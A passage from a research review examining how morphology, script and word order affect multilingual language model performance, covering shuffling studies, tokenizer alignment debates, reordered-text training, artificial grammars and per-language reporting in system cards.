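| Spanish | 25.1% | 95% | 43% | 75% | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| Russian | 27.6% | 97% | 57% | 77% | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| Chinese | 44.3% | 95% | 50% | 70% | 48% | −1% | 1% |

XLM-R gave similar results, with losses of 92% to 98% when all the words were shuffled. Allowing each model five guesses made little difference, as each still found at most 7% of the hidden words in fully shuffled sentences.

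Full shuffling removed 97% of mBERT's accuracy in Russian, and the swaps lowered accuracy more in Russian than in any other language, including English. Russian case endings mark the subject and object in any order, but the models evidently can't use them to make up for lost order in this task.

That doesn't show that the models ignore case, because full shuffling also separates prepositions from their nouns and mixes words from different clauses, which makes the text ungrammatical in Russian too. Case endings may show which noun is the object, but they seldom reveal which verb is missing. Feldman and colleagues did not test people on the same sentences, and a Russian speaker might also restore few of the words. They note that scrambling removes both order and grammaticality, and that results from these two older models may not carry over to newer ones.

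German seems better protected against the swaps, with a loss of 46% compared with 73% in English. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to German's inflection and function words, but the swaps also moved fewer words in German. Dividing the loss by the share of words moved gives 1.3 for German, 1.6 for English and about 1.3 for Russian, which had the largest loss. This calculation is crude because accuracy need not fall in proportion to the number of words moved. Even so, much of the apparent difference between German and the other languages may come from the share of words moved in each.

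Replacing words with their dictionary forms has the same problem. It changed 56% of the words in Russian but under 1% in Chinese, which has hardly any inflection to remove, so Chinese unsurprisingly lost nothing. The results therefore can't show whether the models depend more on word order or on inflection.

They also cannot show how word order and inflection interact. In Russian, shuffling the words lowered mBERT's accuracy by 26.8 points, and replacing them with their dictionary forms lowered it by 15.7. If these losses added up, the two changes together would lower accuracy by 42.5 points, but accuracy could fall by only 27.6. The combined loss therefore had to be smaller than the sum, whether or not word order and inflection give the model the same information. Feldman and colleagues advise caution about this result for the same reason.

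### A gap that the scoring creates

Feldman and colleagues also tested Turkish but moved it to an appendix because accuracy was close to zero even in normal sentences. Their scoring method allows at most six tokens per hidden word. Turkish words with several suffixes often have more, so only 108 sentences were usable for mBERT and 152 for XLM-R.

The words within the limit were still at a disadvantage because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, as with exact match in inflection tasks. A model that predicts each token correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, will restore 70% of one-token words but only 12% of six-token words.

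Some of the Turkish result may reflect real weakness, but the data don't show how much. The scores alone could easily mislead a reader into concluding that the models can't handle agglutinative morphology. Most of the multilingual models in *TurBLiMP* handled Turkish case endings well, although they are newer and larger than mBERT and only had to compare two sentences. Researchers who score whole words should report how many items their length limit removes in each language and break accuracy down by the number of tokens per word.

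### Why shuffling can spare units and ruin predictions

Verma and colleagues found that shuffling leaves many language-associated units in place, while Feldman and colleagues found that it removes almost all accuracy at restoring missing words. Both can be right because the studies measure different abilities. A shuffled Thai sentence keeps its letters and words, so the units that respond to Thai stay active. To restore a missing word, a model also needs to know which words belong together, and shuffling destroys most of that information.

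Another experiment by Verma and colleagues supports this explanation. When they switched off the neurons that were associated with Hindi in both normal and shuffled text, a small Llama model's perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.8 times its normal level. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The Hindi-associated neurons are therefore important for processing Hindi, but their activity is not enough for the model to predict a particular word.

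The two studies also can't show whether script or word order matters more, because they use different models and measures, and neither compares romanization and reordering on the same task. A fair comparison would need to apply each change to the same questions and keep the reordered questions grammatical.

### Reorderings that speakers accept

The six Turkish word orders in *TurBLiMP* met this last condition. EuroLLM lost at most a sixth of its accuracy across them, far less than mBERT and XLM-R lost when words were scrambled, although the tasks also differ. Ungrammatical scrambling probably exaggerates the problems a model will have with real variation in word order.

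Tests that change word order have to move phrases rather than single words to preserve meaning. The Hindi sentence *Rām ne Sītā ko kitāb dī* means "Ram gave Sita a book", where *ne* marks Ram as the giver and *ko* marks Sita as the recipient. *Sītā ko Rām ne kitāb dī* has the same meaning because each name keeps its marker. If only the names swapped places, Sita would be the giver.

*Lost in Reordering* (2026) applies this principle to 1,319 school-level math problems in Hindi and Malayalam. Gemini 2.5 Pro first divided each question into groups of words that belong together. The researchers then shuffled the groups in five ways, without moving any group across certain conjunctions and other linking words. They also made versions that change the grammatical voice, for example from active to passive. Math problems suit this test because the answer is a number, so a model loses no points for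 long words. The main risk is that a grouping error puts a marker with the wrong name. This may change the problem's answer, in which case a model that solves it correctly will be marked wrong. Random orders can also sound odd even when they are grammatical, so native speakers should check a sample.

Recent models can sometimes recover the meaning of scrambled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled the characters of fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to put the characters back in order. A large drop in the ability to restore exact words, like the one Feldman and colleagues measured, may therefore come with a much smaller drop in understanding.

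There is also weak evidence that rare word orders cause newer models some trouble when they write. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) had six models, including GPT-5, rewrite sentences to follow the grammar of invented languages. The models made more errors in languages with uncommon word orders, but the correlation was only 0.29.

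## Training experiments on morphology and word order

A low score in Turkish may mean that Turkish is hard for language models to learn, or that developers have used too little Turkish text or an unsuitable tokenizer. Researchers can't separate these explanations by altering the test text, because the model's training stays the same. They have a better chance if they train their own models, since they can then choose each model's text and tokenizer. If the data or tokenizer is at fault, developers need to improve it, but an inherently hard language would need more data than English to reach the same level, or a different kind of model.

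### The early dispute

The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* traces the argument back to 2018. Cotterell and colleagues compared models in 21 languages and found that they did worse on languages with richer morphology. The effect largely disappeared when every word was replaced with its dictionary form. Gerz and colleagues also found substantial differences in performance related to morphology across 50 languages. In 2019 Mielke and colleagues disagreed, because in their data simple statistics, such as the number of different words in a text, predicted difficulty better than measures of morphology. Basic word order was not a reliable predictor either.

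These positions overlap, because the number of different words in a text, like the type/token ratio, partly reflects the language's morphology.

*Morphology Matters* (2020) revisited the question with models for 92 languages and more measures of morphology. All the models learned from Bible translations, so differences in content could not explain differences in performance. The survey reports that languages with productive case systems were harder to predict with byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common way to build a token vocabulary. BPE repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, even if the result is not a meaningful unit. The gap narrowed when the tokenizer split words along morpheme boundaries, which suggests that part of the difficulty came from the tokenizer.

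### A gap between agglutinative and fusional languages

Arnett and Bergen first reanalysed the data of Gerz and colleagues, who had not controlled for the number of training tokens in each language. When they added that number to the regression, agglutinative languages still had higher perplexities than fusional ones.

Arnett and Bergen then combined published benchmark scores for several families of multilingual models, including BLOOM and Llama 2. Fusional languages scored higher even after a regression accounted for language family, model and task. They say they also controlled for the amount of training data, but the regression formula they describe does not include it.

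The third analysis is the most informative because the amounts of data were equal across languages. It uses 1,989 small monolingual models in 252 languages. Each language has up to 12 models, covering three sizes (from 4.6 to 29.5 million parameters) and four amounts of training text. Morphological type helped predict perplexity even after the regression accounted for model size and data.

The evidence was weaker once the regression also included language family. Arnett and Bergen report a chi-squared statistic of 3.33 with three degrees of freedom and p = 0.02, but that statistic would give p = 0.34. If 3.33 is an F statistic, the usual result of comparing two ordinary regressions, p is about 0.02. They therefore probably mislabeled the statistic but drew the right conclusion.

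### Three possible explanations

Arnett and Bergen first tested the explanation that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places. If a tokenizer splits *evlerden* "from the houses" into *evl* + *erd* + *en*, the model can't recognize the plural *-ler* that it has seen in other words.

To measure this, they created MorphScore, which covers 22 languages, half of them agglutinative and half fusional. Most words in its datasets have one marked morpheme boundary. A tokenizer gets 1 point for a word if it cuts at that boundary and 0 if it cuts only elsewhere. The Basque word *aldiz* has its boundary before the *z*, so *aldi* + *z* scores 1 and *al* + *diz* scores 0. A language's MorphScore is the average over its words, excluding those the tokenizer leaves whole.

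Tokenizers cut at the marked boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66.3% of cases) than in fusional ones (53.3%), the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Alignment also had no significant relationship with perplexity, although, judging by the degrees of freedom, this test covered only 15 languages.

The second explanation was that the tokens in agglutinative languages are of lower quality. Arnett and Bergen measured token quality on parallel text in two ways. The first was the number of tokens needed for the same content, which was 3.5% higher in agglutinative languages but unrelated to perplexity. The second was Rényi entropy, which is high when a text uses the whole vocabulary evenly and low when a few tokens make up most of the text. Rényi entropy was 0.547 in agglutinative languages and 0.488 in fusional ones. In a regression on perplexity, it accounted for about 3%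 of the variance and morphological type for 10%, so token quality could be only a small part of the explanation.

Arnett and Bergen tested the third explanation, data size, with the Goldfish models, whose developers had scaled the training data by byte premium to give each language a similar amount of content. The mean perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference they report as not significant. They conclude that no language is harder or easier to learn because of its morphological type, and that differences in training data size explain the performance gap between the two types.

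### A gap that is not significant

A perplexity of 143.62 instead of 132.63 means the models gave the correct next token a roughly 8% lower probability. The difference could be due to chance, but it is unclear how likely that is because the published statistics are inconsistent. Arnett and Bergen report a t statistic of 1.180 with about 137 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.077. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two types of language were equal. A t of 1.18 would give p = 0.24, while a t of 1.78 would give the reported 0.077, so one digit is probably wrong.

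Neither p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but that doesn't show the gap is gone. If the t statistic is 1.78, the standard error of the difference is about 6.2 points and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 23. The data are compatible with no gap and with one twice the measured size.

Poelman and colleagues make this objection in their reply. They point out that if the two types were equal, only about one experiment in 13 would produce a difference this large. Researchers normally assume that a treatment has no effect until the data show otherwise, but Arnett and Bergen treat the lack of a significant result after scaling the data as evidence that the scaling worked. By that logic, a small or noisy experiment is more likely to support their conclusion than a large and precise one.

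Finding a significant gap before scaling and a non-significant one after it also doesn't show that scaling reduced the gap. With a standard error of 6 points, a gap of 13 is significant and a gap of 11 is not, although they differ by only 2 points. A proper test would compare the two gaps directly. Arnett and Bergen don't report a difference in mean perplexity for the earlier 1,989 models, so a reader can't tell whether or how much the gap shrank.

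### Conditions that changed between the tests

Scaling the data was not the only difference between the tests, as Poelman and colleagues show:

| Explanation | Agglutinative languages | Fusional languages | Maximum vocabulary | Text used to build the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 11 | 32,000 | 10,000 lines |
| Token quality | 37 | 16 | 32,000 | 10,000 lines |
| Data size | 85 | 64 | 50,000 | 100 MiB |

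Some languages count twice because they appear in two scripts. Only three languages appear in all three tests. The Goldfish models also differed from the earlier models in tokenizers, training texts and sizes, and any of these differences could have affected the gap.

One of Arnett and Bergen's own results is another reason to doubt that the gap narrowed because of data size. The 1,989 earlier models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, and agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content, so the agglutinative models learned from about 3% less content on average than the fusional ones. Removing such a small shortage should make little difference to perplexity. Larger vocabularies and better tokenizers seem at least as likely to have narrowed the gap.

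Poelman and colleagues found other problems when they examined the published analysis scripts. Each measurement of token quality appeared three times, which makes a test statistic about √3 times too large. Correcting this raises the p-value for the 3.5% difference in token counts from 0.014 to about 0.16, while the difference in Rényi entropy remains significant. But the researchers who proposed that measure consider even use of the vocabulary desirable, so by their standard agglutinative languages would have the better tokenizers.

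Most of the Goldfish models have a perplexity between 110 and 140, but four are above 300, three of them for agglutinative languages and one for a fusional language. These four raise the average more for agglutinative languages and increase the standard error, which makes any real gap harder to detect.

To isolate the effect of byte premiums, Poelman and colleagues suggest training two models per language that differ only in the amount of training data. One would train on, say, 10 MiB and the other on that amount multiplied by the language's byte premium. Both would use the same tokenizer and test text. Researchers would then check whether the gap between the two types of language is smaller among the models trained on the adjusted amounts. Poelman and colleagues did not run this experiment, which would be large.

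### Whether perplexity can compare languages

All of this assumes that perplexities in different languages are comparable. Poelman and colleagues doubt it, even for parallel text. In their hypothetical example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on the sentence *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, which can be correctly translated as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". If an English model has a perplexity of 22 on the first translation and 18 on the second, the choice of translation decides which model looks better.

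A long test text would even out many accidents of translation, but not a consistent habit of translators, such as using longer and more explicit sentences than the original. Differences between tokenizers also affect perplexity. Converting perplexity to a per-character measure corrects for this on a single text, but it doesn't make texts in two languages equally predictable.

The agreement tests avoid some of these problems, because they compare two sentences within one language. Mueller and colleagues' LSTMs, trained on equal amounts of text, were more accurate in the four more inflected languages than in English. This is evidence against the idea that rich morphology generally hurts performance, but it is weak because none of the five languages is agglutinative.

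Researchers also disagree about what "harder" means. Agglutinative languages tend to have longer words, which can raise their byte premium, so scaling by byte premium gives some of them more text partly because of their morphology. Such a language may be no harder to learn than English when data is measured by content, even though it needs more bytes to reach the same level. Poelman and colleagues argue that the need for scaling could just as well count as evidence that morphology matters. For a developer with a fixed number of bytes to train on, bytes are the relevant measure.

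The survey attributes the apparent gaps from rich morphology mostly to tokenization and data. This view relies partly on Arnett and Bergen, so it is less certain than it sounds, but the evidence that better tokenization narrows the gap does not depend on their study.

Scaling by byte premium has nevertheless become a practical substitute for parallel data. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) uses it to balance text, mostly news, in 18 languages, starting from 250,000 English sentences. The paper acknowledges that parallel training and test data would be better but are hard to obtain for so many languages.

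### Suffixes that MorphScore does not test

MorphScore checks only the boundary between a stem and its suffixes, and it does not penalize extra cuts. Poelman and colleagues illustrate both limitations with the English *gathered* and the Turkish *arabaları* "cars" (as a direct object), which consists of *araba* "car" + *-lar* plural + *-ı* accusative. In the table below, precision is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are correct, and recall is the share of the true boundaries that it finds:

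| Tokens | MorphScore | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *gather* + *ed* | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *g* + *a* + *t* + *h* + *e* + *r* + *e* + *d* | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| *araba* + *lar* + *ı* | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *araba* + *ları* | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| *arabalar* + *ı* | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A tokenizer that cuts every word into single letters would have a perfect MorphScore. The measure also misses errors between suffixes, which occur only in words with several suffixes. Poelman and colleagues think these errors may do more damage than a wrong cut after the stem, because suffixes are short and may become unrecognizable if they lose a letter.

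They therefore measured how well the Goldfish tokenizers found all the morpheme boundaries in 13 languages. The F1 score was 56 in Hungarian and 47 in Turkish but only 25 in Finnish, although all three languages are agglutinative. Scores in the fusional languages ranged from 16 in Portuguese to 43 in Swedish. In ten of the 13 languages, the tokenizers found the boundary after the stem more often than those between suffixes. Recall in Hungarian, for example, was 71% after the stem and 44% between suffixes.

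Scores also varied a lot within each language type, which the original averages didn't show. English had the second-highest MorphScore of the 22 languages, and five fusional languages scored higher than Turkish, so it is doubtful that tokenizers suit agglutinative languages better. But neither type is consistently better aligned, so these results don't support the opposite claim either, that the performance gap arises because tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places.

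Before this criticism appeared, Arnett and colleagues had extended MorphScore to 70 languages and added precision, which penalizes extra cuts. They compared alignment with the performance of five families of pretrained models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on seven tasks. Alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variance in scores when they measured it by recall and 0.5% when they used precision. Models did slightly worse in languages with better alignment.

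Good alignment is unlikely to harm a model. Llama 2's tokenizer had the highest recall, 0.56, but its precision was only 0.13. It cuts words in several non-Latin scripts into such small pieces that it hits many morpheme boundaries by accident. A model will often do badly in these languages anyway, because it has seen little text in them.

The extended version still doesn't test boundaries between suffixes. It finds the part of a word that matches the dictionary form and treats everything after it as one suffix. It splits *evlerden* into *ev* + *lerden*, so a tokenizer that correctly produces *ev* + *ler* + *den* has a precision of one half. The low correlation is good evidence that this measure can't predict performance, but weaker evidence that how a tokenizer splits suffixes doesn't matter in agglutinative languages.

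### Accessor variety

Another reason agglutinative languages might have higher perplexities, according to Poelman and colleagues, is that a model has more ways to continue a word. The English *book* usually ends there or continues with *-s*. The Finnish *kirja* "book" can become *kirjan* "of the book", *kirjassa* "in the book", *kirjasta* "from the book" and many other forms.

Accessor variety measures this. For each token, it counts how many different tokens occur next to it within a word:

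AV(t) = number of different tokens that follow t at least once

If the token *book* is followed by *s*, *ed* and *ing* in a corpus, its accessor variety is 3. The same count is possible for the tokens that come before it. Because a larger corpus would contain more combinations, Poelman and colleagues count within windows of 1,000 neighbouring tokens, then average over the vocabulary. They used two collections, translated speeches from the European Parliament and ordinary web text:

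| Language | Morphological type | Parliament | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | isolating | – | 3.37 |
| English | fusional | 2.12 | 5.74 |
| German | fusional | 4.04 | 8.84 |
| Lithuanian | fusional | 6.26 | 11.95 |
| Indonesian | agglutinative | – | 6.01 |
| Turkish | agglutinative | – | 9.66 |
| Hungarian | agglutinative | 6.69 | 13.66 |
| Finnish | agglutinative | 7.14 | 14.49 |
| Malayalam | agglutinative | – | 20.34 |

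In the parliamentary speeches, the three agglutinative languages have the highest accessor variety of all 21, but Lithuanian is only just behind Estonian. In web text the two types overlap: Lithuanian has a higher value than Turkish, and Indonesian is close to English. A single "agglutinative" label hides these differences. Researchers can also calculate accessor variety without a linguist classifying the language first.

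The values depend heavily on the text, so they are comparable only within one collection. For example, English web text has a value of 5.74, not far below the 7.14 of Finnish speeches. The averages also leave out tokens that nearly always form whole words. In the speeches, these tokens make up 59% of the English vocabulary but only 29% of the Finnish one. Including them would probably widen the gap between the two languages.

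The relative difference in accessor variety between languages is smaller when counts cross word boundaries. In the speeches, Lithuanian has 2.6 times the accessor variety of French within words (6.26 against 2.39), but only 1.6 times as much when the next token can belong to a new word (26.16 against 15.93). Models have to predict both kinds of token, so the within-word figures exaggerate how much the prediction task differs between the two languages.

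The link to perplexity is still a hypothesis. Poelman and colleagues did not calculate accessor variety on the text for which Arnett and Bergen have perplexities, because they found that text too short for stable results. The next ending can also be easy to predict even when many are possible. Finnish adjectives take the same case as their noun, so after *isossa* "in the big", a model can predict *talossa* "in the house" rather than any other form of *talo*. Accessor variety is based on only one neighbouring token, so it doesn't account for such clues.

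### Training on reordered text

Word order is easier to manipulate than morphology, because researchers can rearrange a text without changing its words. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch on reordered text and tested each one on text reordered in the same way. Unlike mBERT and XLM-R in the shuffling tests, these models had a chance to learn the new order.

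The text came from the European Parliament, with 650,000 training sentences in each of ten languages. English, French, Portuguese, Danish and Swedish have fairly fixed word order. Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish have freer order. For every sentence length up to 80 words, the researchers drew one new order and applied it to all sentences of that length. The probability of drawing an order was

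P(order) = e^(−θd) / Z

where d is the number of swaps between neighbouring words that would restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter θ controls how much order survives:

| θ | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large and positive | original order | the robot paints the cat |
| 1 | small local changes | robot the paints cat the |
| 0 | every order equally likely | any of the possible orders |
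| Large and negative | reversal | cat the paints robot the |

The example for θ = 1 needs two swaps to restore, so it is e⁻², or 0.14, times as likely as the original order.

Using one rule per sentence length keeps the altered language systematic. If each sentence had its own random order, the text would be harder for any learner to predict, and researchers could learn little about language models from the experiment. But a sentence's length, and therefore its rule, isn't available to a left-to-right model at the start of the sentence, which may cause some of the difficulty.

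Mayer Martins and colleagues trained 1,400 models at 28 values of θ. They measured surprisal, the average negative log probability of the next token (the logarithm of perplexity). Surprisal rose in every language as word order became less regular and was highest near θ = 0. The typical difference between a text and its reversed version was only about 6% of the increase caused by irregular order, and it slightly favoured the reversed version.

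Reversal puts English objects before their verbs and turns prepositions into postpositions, as in Japanese. Small models learned reversed English about as well as normal English, so head-final order, in which the main word of a phrase comes last, is probably not hard to learn in itself. If so, the lower translation scores of head-final languages must have another cause, such as less training data or different word orders in the source and target languages. The comparison is imperfect because reversal also puts the subject last, unlike in Japanese.

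The increase in surprisal from irregular word order did not differ significantly between languages with free word order and the other group (p = 0.55), although the groups clearly differed in surprisal on normal text. With five languages in each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

### Vocabulary as a predictor

The number of frequent words in a language predicted the results better than whether its word order was labeled "free" or "fixed". Mayer Martins and colleagues calculated coverage, the share of a text made up of its most common words. Coverage rises more slowly in Finnish or Czech than in English because their text is spread over more word forms. They combined coverage with sentence length, word length, fertility and similar measures, and predicted each language's surprisal from the other nine.

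The predictions explained 97% of the variance in surprisal. Much of that variance is the rise in surprisal as word order becomes irregular, which is similar in all ten languages. At a fixed value of θ, the measures explained an average of 79% of the variance between languages. That is still a lot, but the result comes from ten European languages and from measures closely related to one another.

These results partly reconcile the two sides of the early dispute. The number of different words and the evenness of their frequencies predict difficulty, as Mielke and colleagues found, but these statistics also reflect a language's morphology and word order. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that the statistics describe these properties in more detail than coarse labels do, but they don't claim that vocabulary causes the differences in difficulty.

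Their analysis also links complex morphology to greater robustness against irregular word order. Part of this link may come from measuring surprisal per token. Reordering whole words leaves the tokens inside each word in place, so the added difficulty falls mostly on the first token of a word. If reordering adds 3 units of surprisal per word in two languages, the increase per token is 2.5 in a language with 1.2 tokens per word and 1.5 in a language with 2 tokens per word. The second language looks more robust, although the increase per word is the same.

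When Mayer Martins and colleagues reordered tokens instead of words, surprisal was higher overall, and it rose most in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, where words tend to have more tokens. Reordering tokens breaks up words as well as sentences, so researchers who use this method could mistake the effect of damaged word forms for sensitivity to word order.

### Languages with invented grammars

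Because real languages always differ in several ways at once, *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (2019) proposed rewriting English sentences into artificial languages that differ from English in word order, case marking or agreement. In one version, the verb carries suffixes that agree with both its subject and its object. The models were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older family of designs that includes LSTMs.

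The alternative is to generate a language from an invented grammar. This gives researchers full control over the language, while rewritten text keeps more of the richness of real sentences but may also contain errors from the rewriting rules. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, used a grammar with five switches:

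| Switch | Setting 0 | Setting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic order | subject-object-verb | verb-object-subject |
| Word like "that" | before its clause | after its clause |
| Word like "on" | after the noun | before the noun |
| Adjective | before the noun | after the noun |
| Relative clause | before the noun | after the noun |

Five switches, each with two settings, give 2⁵ = 32 languages. All use the same words, mostly English, so they have the same tokens. Subjects and objects carry markers based on Japanese, as in *Tom ga Jerry o chased*.

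The languages also contain crossing dependencies, a construction found in Swiss German. In Swiss German word order, "we helped Hans paint the house" becomes "we Hans the house helped paint". *Hans* belongs with *helped* and *the house* with *paint*, so lines connecting the words in each pair would cross. Linguists have found this construction only in languages with subject-object-verb or verb-object-subject order, so the study covers only those two.

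El-Naggar and colleagues compared simple RNNs, LSTMs and Transformers, each with and without a stack. A stack is a memory that returns the most recent item first, which suits clauses nested inside other clauses. One type, the superposition stack, blends all possible contents into a single memory. Another, the nondeterministic stack, tracks several possible histories and is more powerful in theory.

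### Which orders each architecture finds easier

Each model learned from 70,000 sentences of three to eight words and then had to predict both new short sentences and longer ones. El-Naggar and colleagues checked whether perplexity was lower for orders that are common among the world's languages, according to WALS. A negative correlation means that a model finds common orders easier. These are the results for five of the nine designs:

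| Model | Perplexity, short sentences | Perplexity, long sentences | Correlation, medium sentences | Correlation, long sentences | Correlation, nested clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 33.4 | 345.7 | −0.66 | −0.57 | −0.25 |
| RNN with superposition stack | 33.3 | 249.0 | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| LSTM with superposition stack | 33.5 | 415.2 | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.55 |
| Transformer | 33.3 | 289.2 | −0.58 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
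| Transformer with superposition stack | 33.3 | 291.9 | −0.44 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

RNNs, and LSTMs with a superposition stack, generally did better with common word orders. Transformers did so only on medium-length sentences of nine or ten words. On sentences that combine crossing dependencies with relative clauses, they tended to do better with rarer orders, and in one such test the correlation reached 0.58. Whether the same Transformer design does better with common or rare orders therefore seems to depend on the test sentences.

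Word order made almost no difference on short sentences, which resembled the training data. The Transformer's average perplexity on these was 33.32, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across the 32 languages. On medium sentences, the average was 84.1 and the standard deviation 10.9. The models could evidently learn all 32 orders equally well, but they differed in how well they generalized to longer sentences.

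The RNN with a superposition stack had the lowest average perplexity across all tests. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that its limited memory helps it learn the right generalizations, in line with a theory that children learn language well partly because they can remember less. But results for some of the more powerful designs varied a lot between training runs, so unstable training may also have worsened their scores.

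Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether models favour natural word orders. Mayer Martins and colleagues cite one 2025 study that found no consistent preference for natural over artificial languages and another that found a moderate one. An earlier study by El-Naggar and colleagues found a preference for grammars that put the main word of a phrase first. This fits the slight advantage of reversed text only loosely, since English and French already tend to put that word first.

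### From toy grammars to large models

These models have about 200,000 parameters and learned from at most 560,000 words, whereas large language models have billions of parameters and learn from trillions of words. A preference for one word order matters most when there is too little data to learn another. The preference may therefore disappear in languages with plenty of text and persist in those with little, but the toy results alone can't show whether it does.

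The invented languages also lack much of what makes real ones difficult. Every word belongs to a single category, unlike the English *paint*, which can be a noun or a verb. The generator picks words at random within each category, so a model can't use meaning to guess who did what to whom, as it usually could in a real text containing *cat*, *mouse* and *chased*.

All 32 languages mark subjects and objects, so the experiment also doesn't cover languages such as English that rely on order alone. It can't show whether a model would learn English order more easily than Japanese order, the comparison most relevant to multilingual benchmarks. Rearranged text from real languages is more useful for that question than invented grammars, though experiments with it have so far used mainly European languages and small models.

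## How to report results by morphology, script and word order

Most people who choose a language model cannot test it in dozens of languages, so they rely on the results its developer publishes. These usually appear in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its test results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model since replaced by Fable 5.2, covers two multilingual benchmarks. Global MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Fable 5.1 averages 94.0%, up from 93.6% for Fable 5, its predecessor. MILU tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, and Fable 5.1 averages 93.0%. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the card that "output quality varies by language", but its discussion of the two benchmarks gives no score for any single language.

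An average of 94.0 over 42 languages can come from very different sets of scores. Every language could be close to 94, or 37 of them could average 95.9 while the other five score 80. The 0.4-point gain over Fable 5 could be a small improvement in every language or a 17-point improvement in one.

Separate MILU scores for the Dravidian and Indo-Aryan languages would be especially informative. All ten Indian languages in MILU put the verb last, so basic word order couldn't explain a gap between the four agglutinative Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) and the six Indo-Aryan ones. The gap could still come from ancestry or the amount of training text.

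OpenAI has published more detail in the past. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI gave accuracy on school science questions in English and five African languages, together with the number of questions:

| Language | Script | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 523 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Swahili | Latin | 520 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Hausa | Latin | 475 | 28.8 | 75.4 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 518 | 27.4 | 71.4 |
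| Northern Sotho | Latin | 520 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 520 | 31.7 | 65.8 |

GPT-4 scored close to chance in four of the languages, which its average of 48.5 doesn't show. Script alone can't explain the low scores, since GPT-4o scored higher in Amharic than in two languages with Latin script.

OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 also gave results for each language, according to *GPT-5*, an article in the translation trade magazine MultiLingual. On a professionally translated version of MMLU, GPT-5-thinking did slightly worse than the older o3 in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, equally well in Brazilian Portuguese, and slightly better in eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. These gains and losses would partly cancel out in an average.

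More recent cards seem to devote less space to languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on multilingual performance, only a link to a list of languages ChatGPT supports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has no heading for languages in its sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. Both cards deal mainly with safety, so OpenAI may well run multilingual tests that it doesn't describe there.

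The idea of breaking results down this way comes from research on fairness between groups of people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model and report its performance separately for different groups. It also asked for results on combinations of groups, because a model can do well for women and for older people but badly for older women. Similarly, a model could handle agglutinative languages and non-Latin scripts well but have trouble with agglutinative languages in non-Latin scripts. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the results depend on choices such as which groups to compare and what data to use, so developers should explain these choices when they publish the scores.

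### Choosing languages that separate the properties

The first choice is which languages to test. Diverse languages may differ in morphology, script and word order all at once, so a diverse sample is not enough to separate their effects. Turkish is agglutinative, uses Latin script and puts the verb last, while Chinese is isolating, uses Chinese characters and puts the verb between the subject and object. If a model does better in Chinese, any of these differences could be the reason, and so could the much larger amount of Chinese text.

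A better sample covers as many combinations of morphology, script and word order as possible. Three morphological types, two kinds of script (Latin and other) and two word orders (SVO and SOV) make 12 combinations. Three languages for each would make 36, fewer than Global MMLU has. Some combinations will stay empty because few isolating languages with SOV order have test sets in any script. Developers should list these gaps so that readers don't assume those combinations were tested.

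Within such a sample, some pairs of languages differ mainly in one property:

| Comparison | Shared properties | Main difference | Still uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Vietnamese | Latin script, SVO | agglutinative or isolating | ancestry, amount of text, spaces between Vietnamese syllables |
| Finnish and Turkish | Latin script, agglutinative | SVO or SOV | ancestry, amount of text, more stem changes in Finnish |
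| Chinese and Vietnamese | isolating, SVO | characters or Latin script | ancestry, far more Chinese text |
| Hindi and Urdu | most of the grammar, SOV | Devanagari or Arabic script | formal vocabulary, amount of text |
| Serbian in two scripts | language and content | Cyrillic or Latin script | amount of text in each script, related languages |

The Serbian comparison comes closest to an experiment, because Serbian speakers use both alphabets and a simple program can convert Cyrillic into Latin letters with almost no loss, which isn't the case when romanizing Nepali. But a model may have seen more Serbian in one alphabet than in the other. Training text in Croatian and Bosnian, which are nearly identical to Serbian and mostly use Latin letters, also gives the Latin version an advantage. So a higher score in Latin letters would be weak evidence that the alphabet itself is easier.

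None of these pairs can settle a question alone. If Finnish scores higher than Turkish, the reason could be anything in the last column. The case for word order would be stronger if several unrelated pairs showed the same gap, especially if the language with less text sometimes scored higher.

### Recording features and publishing every score

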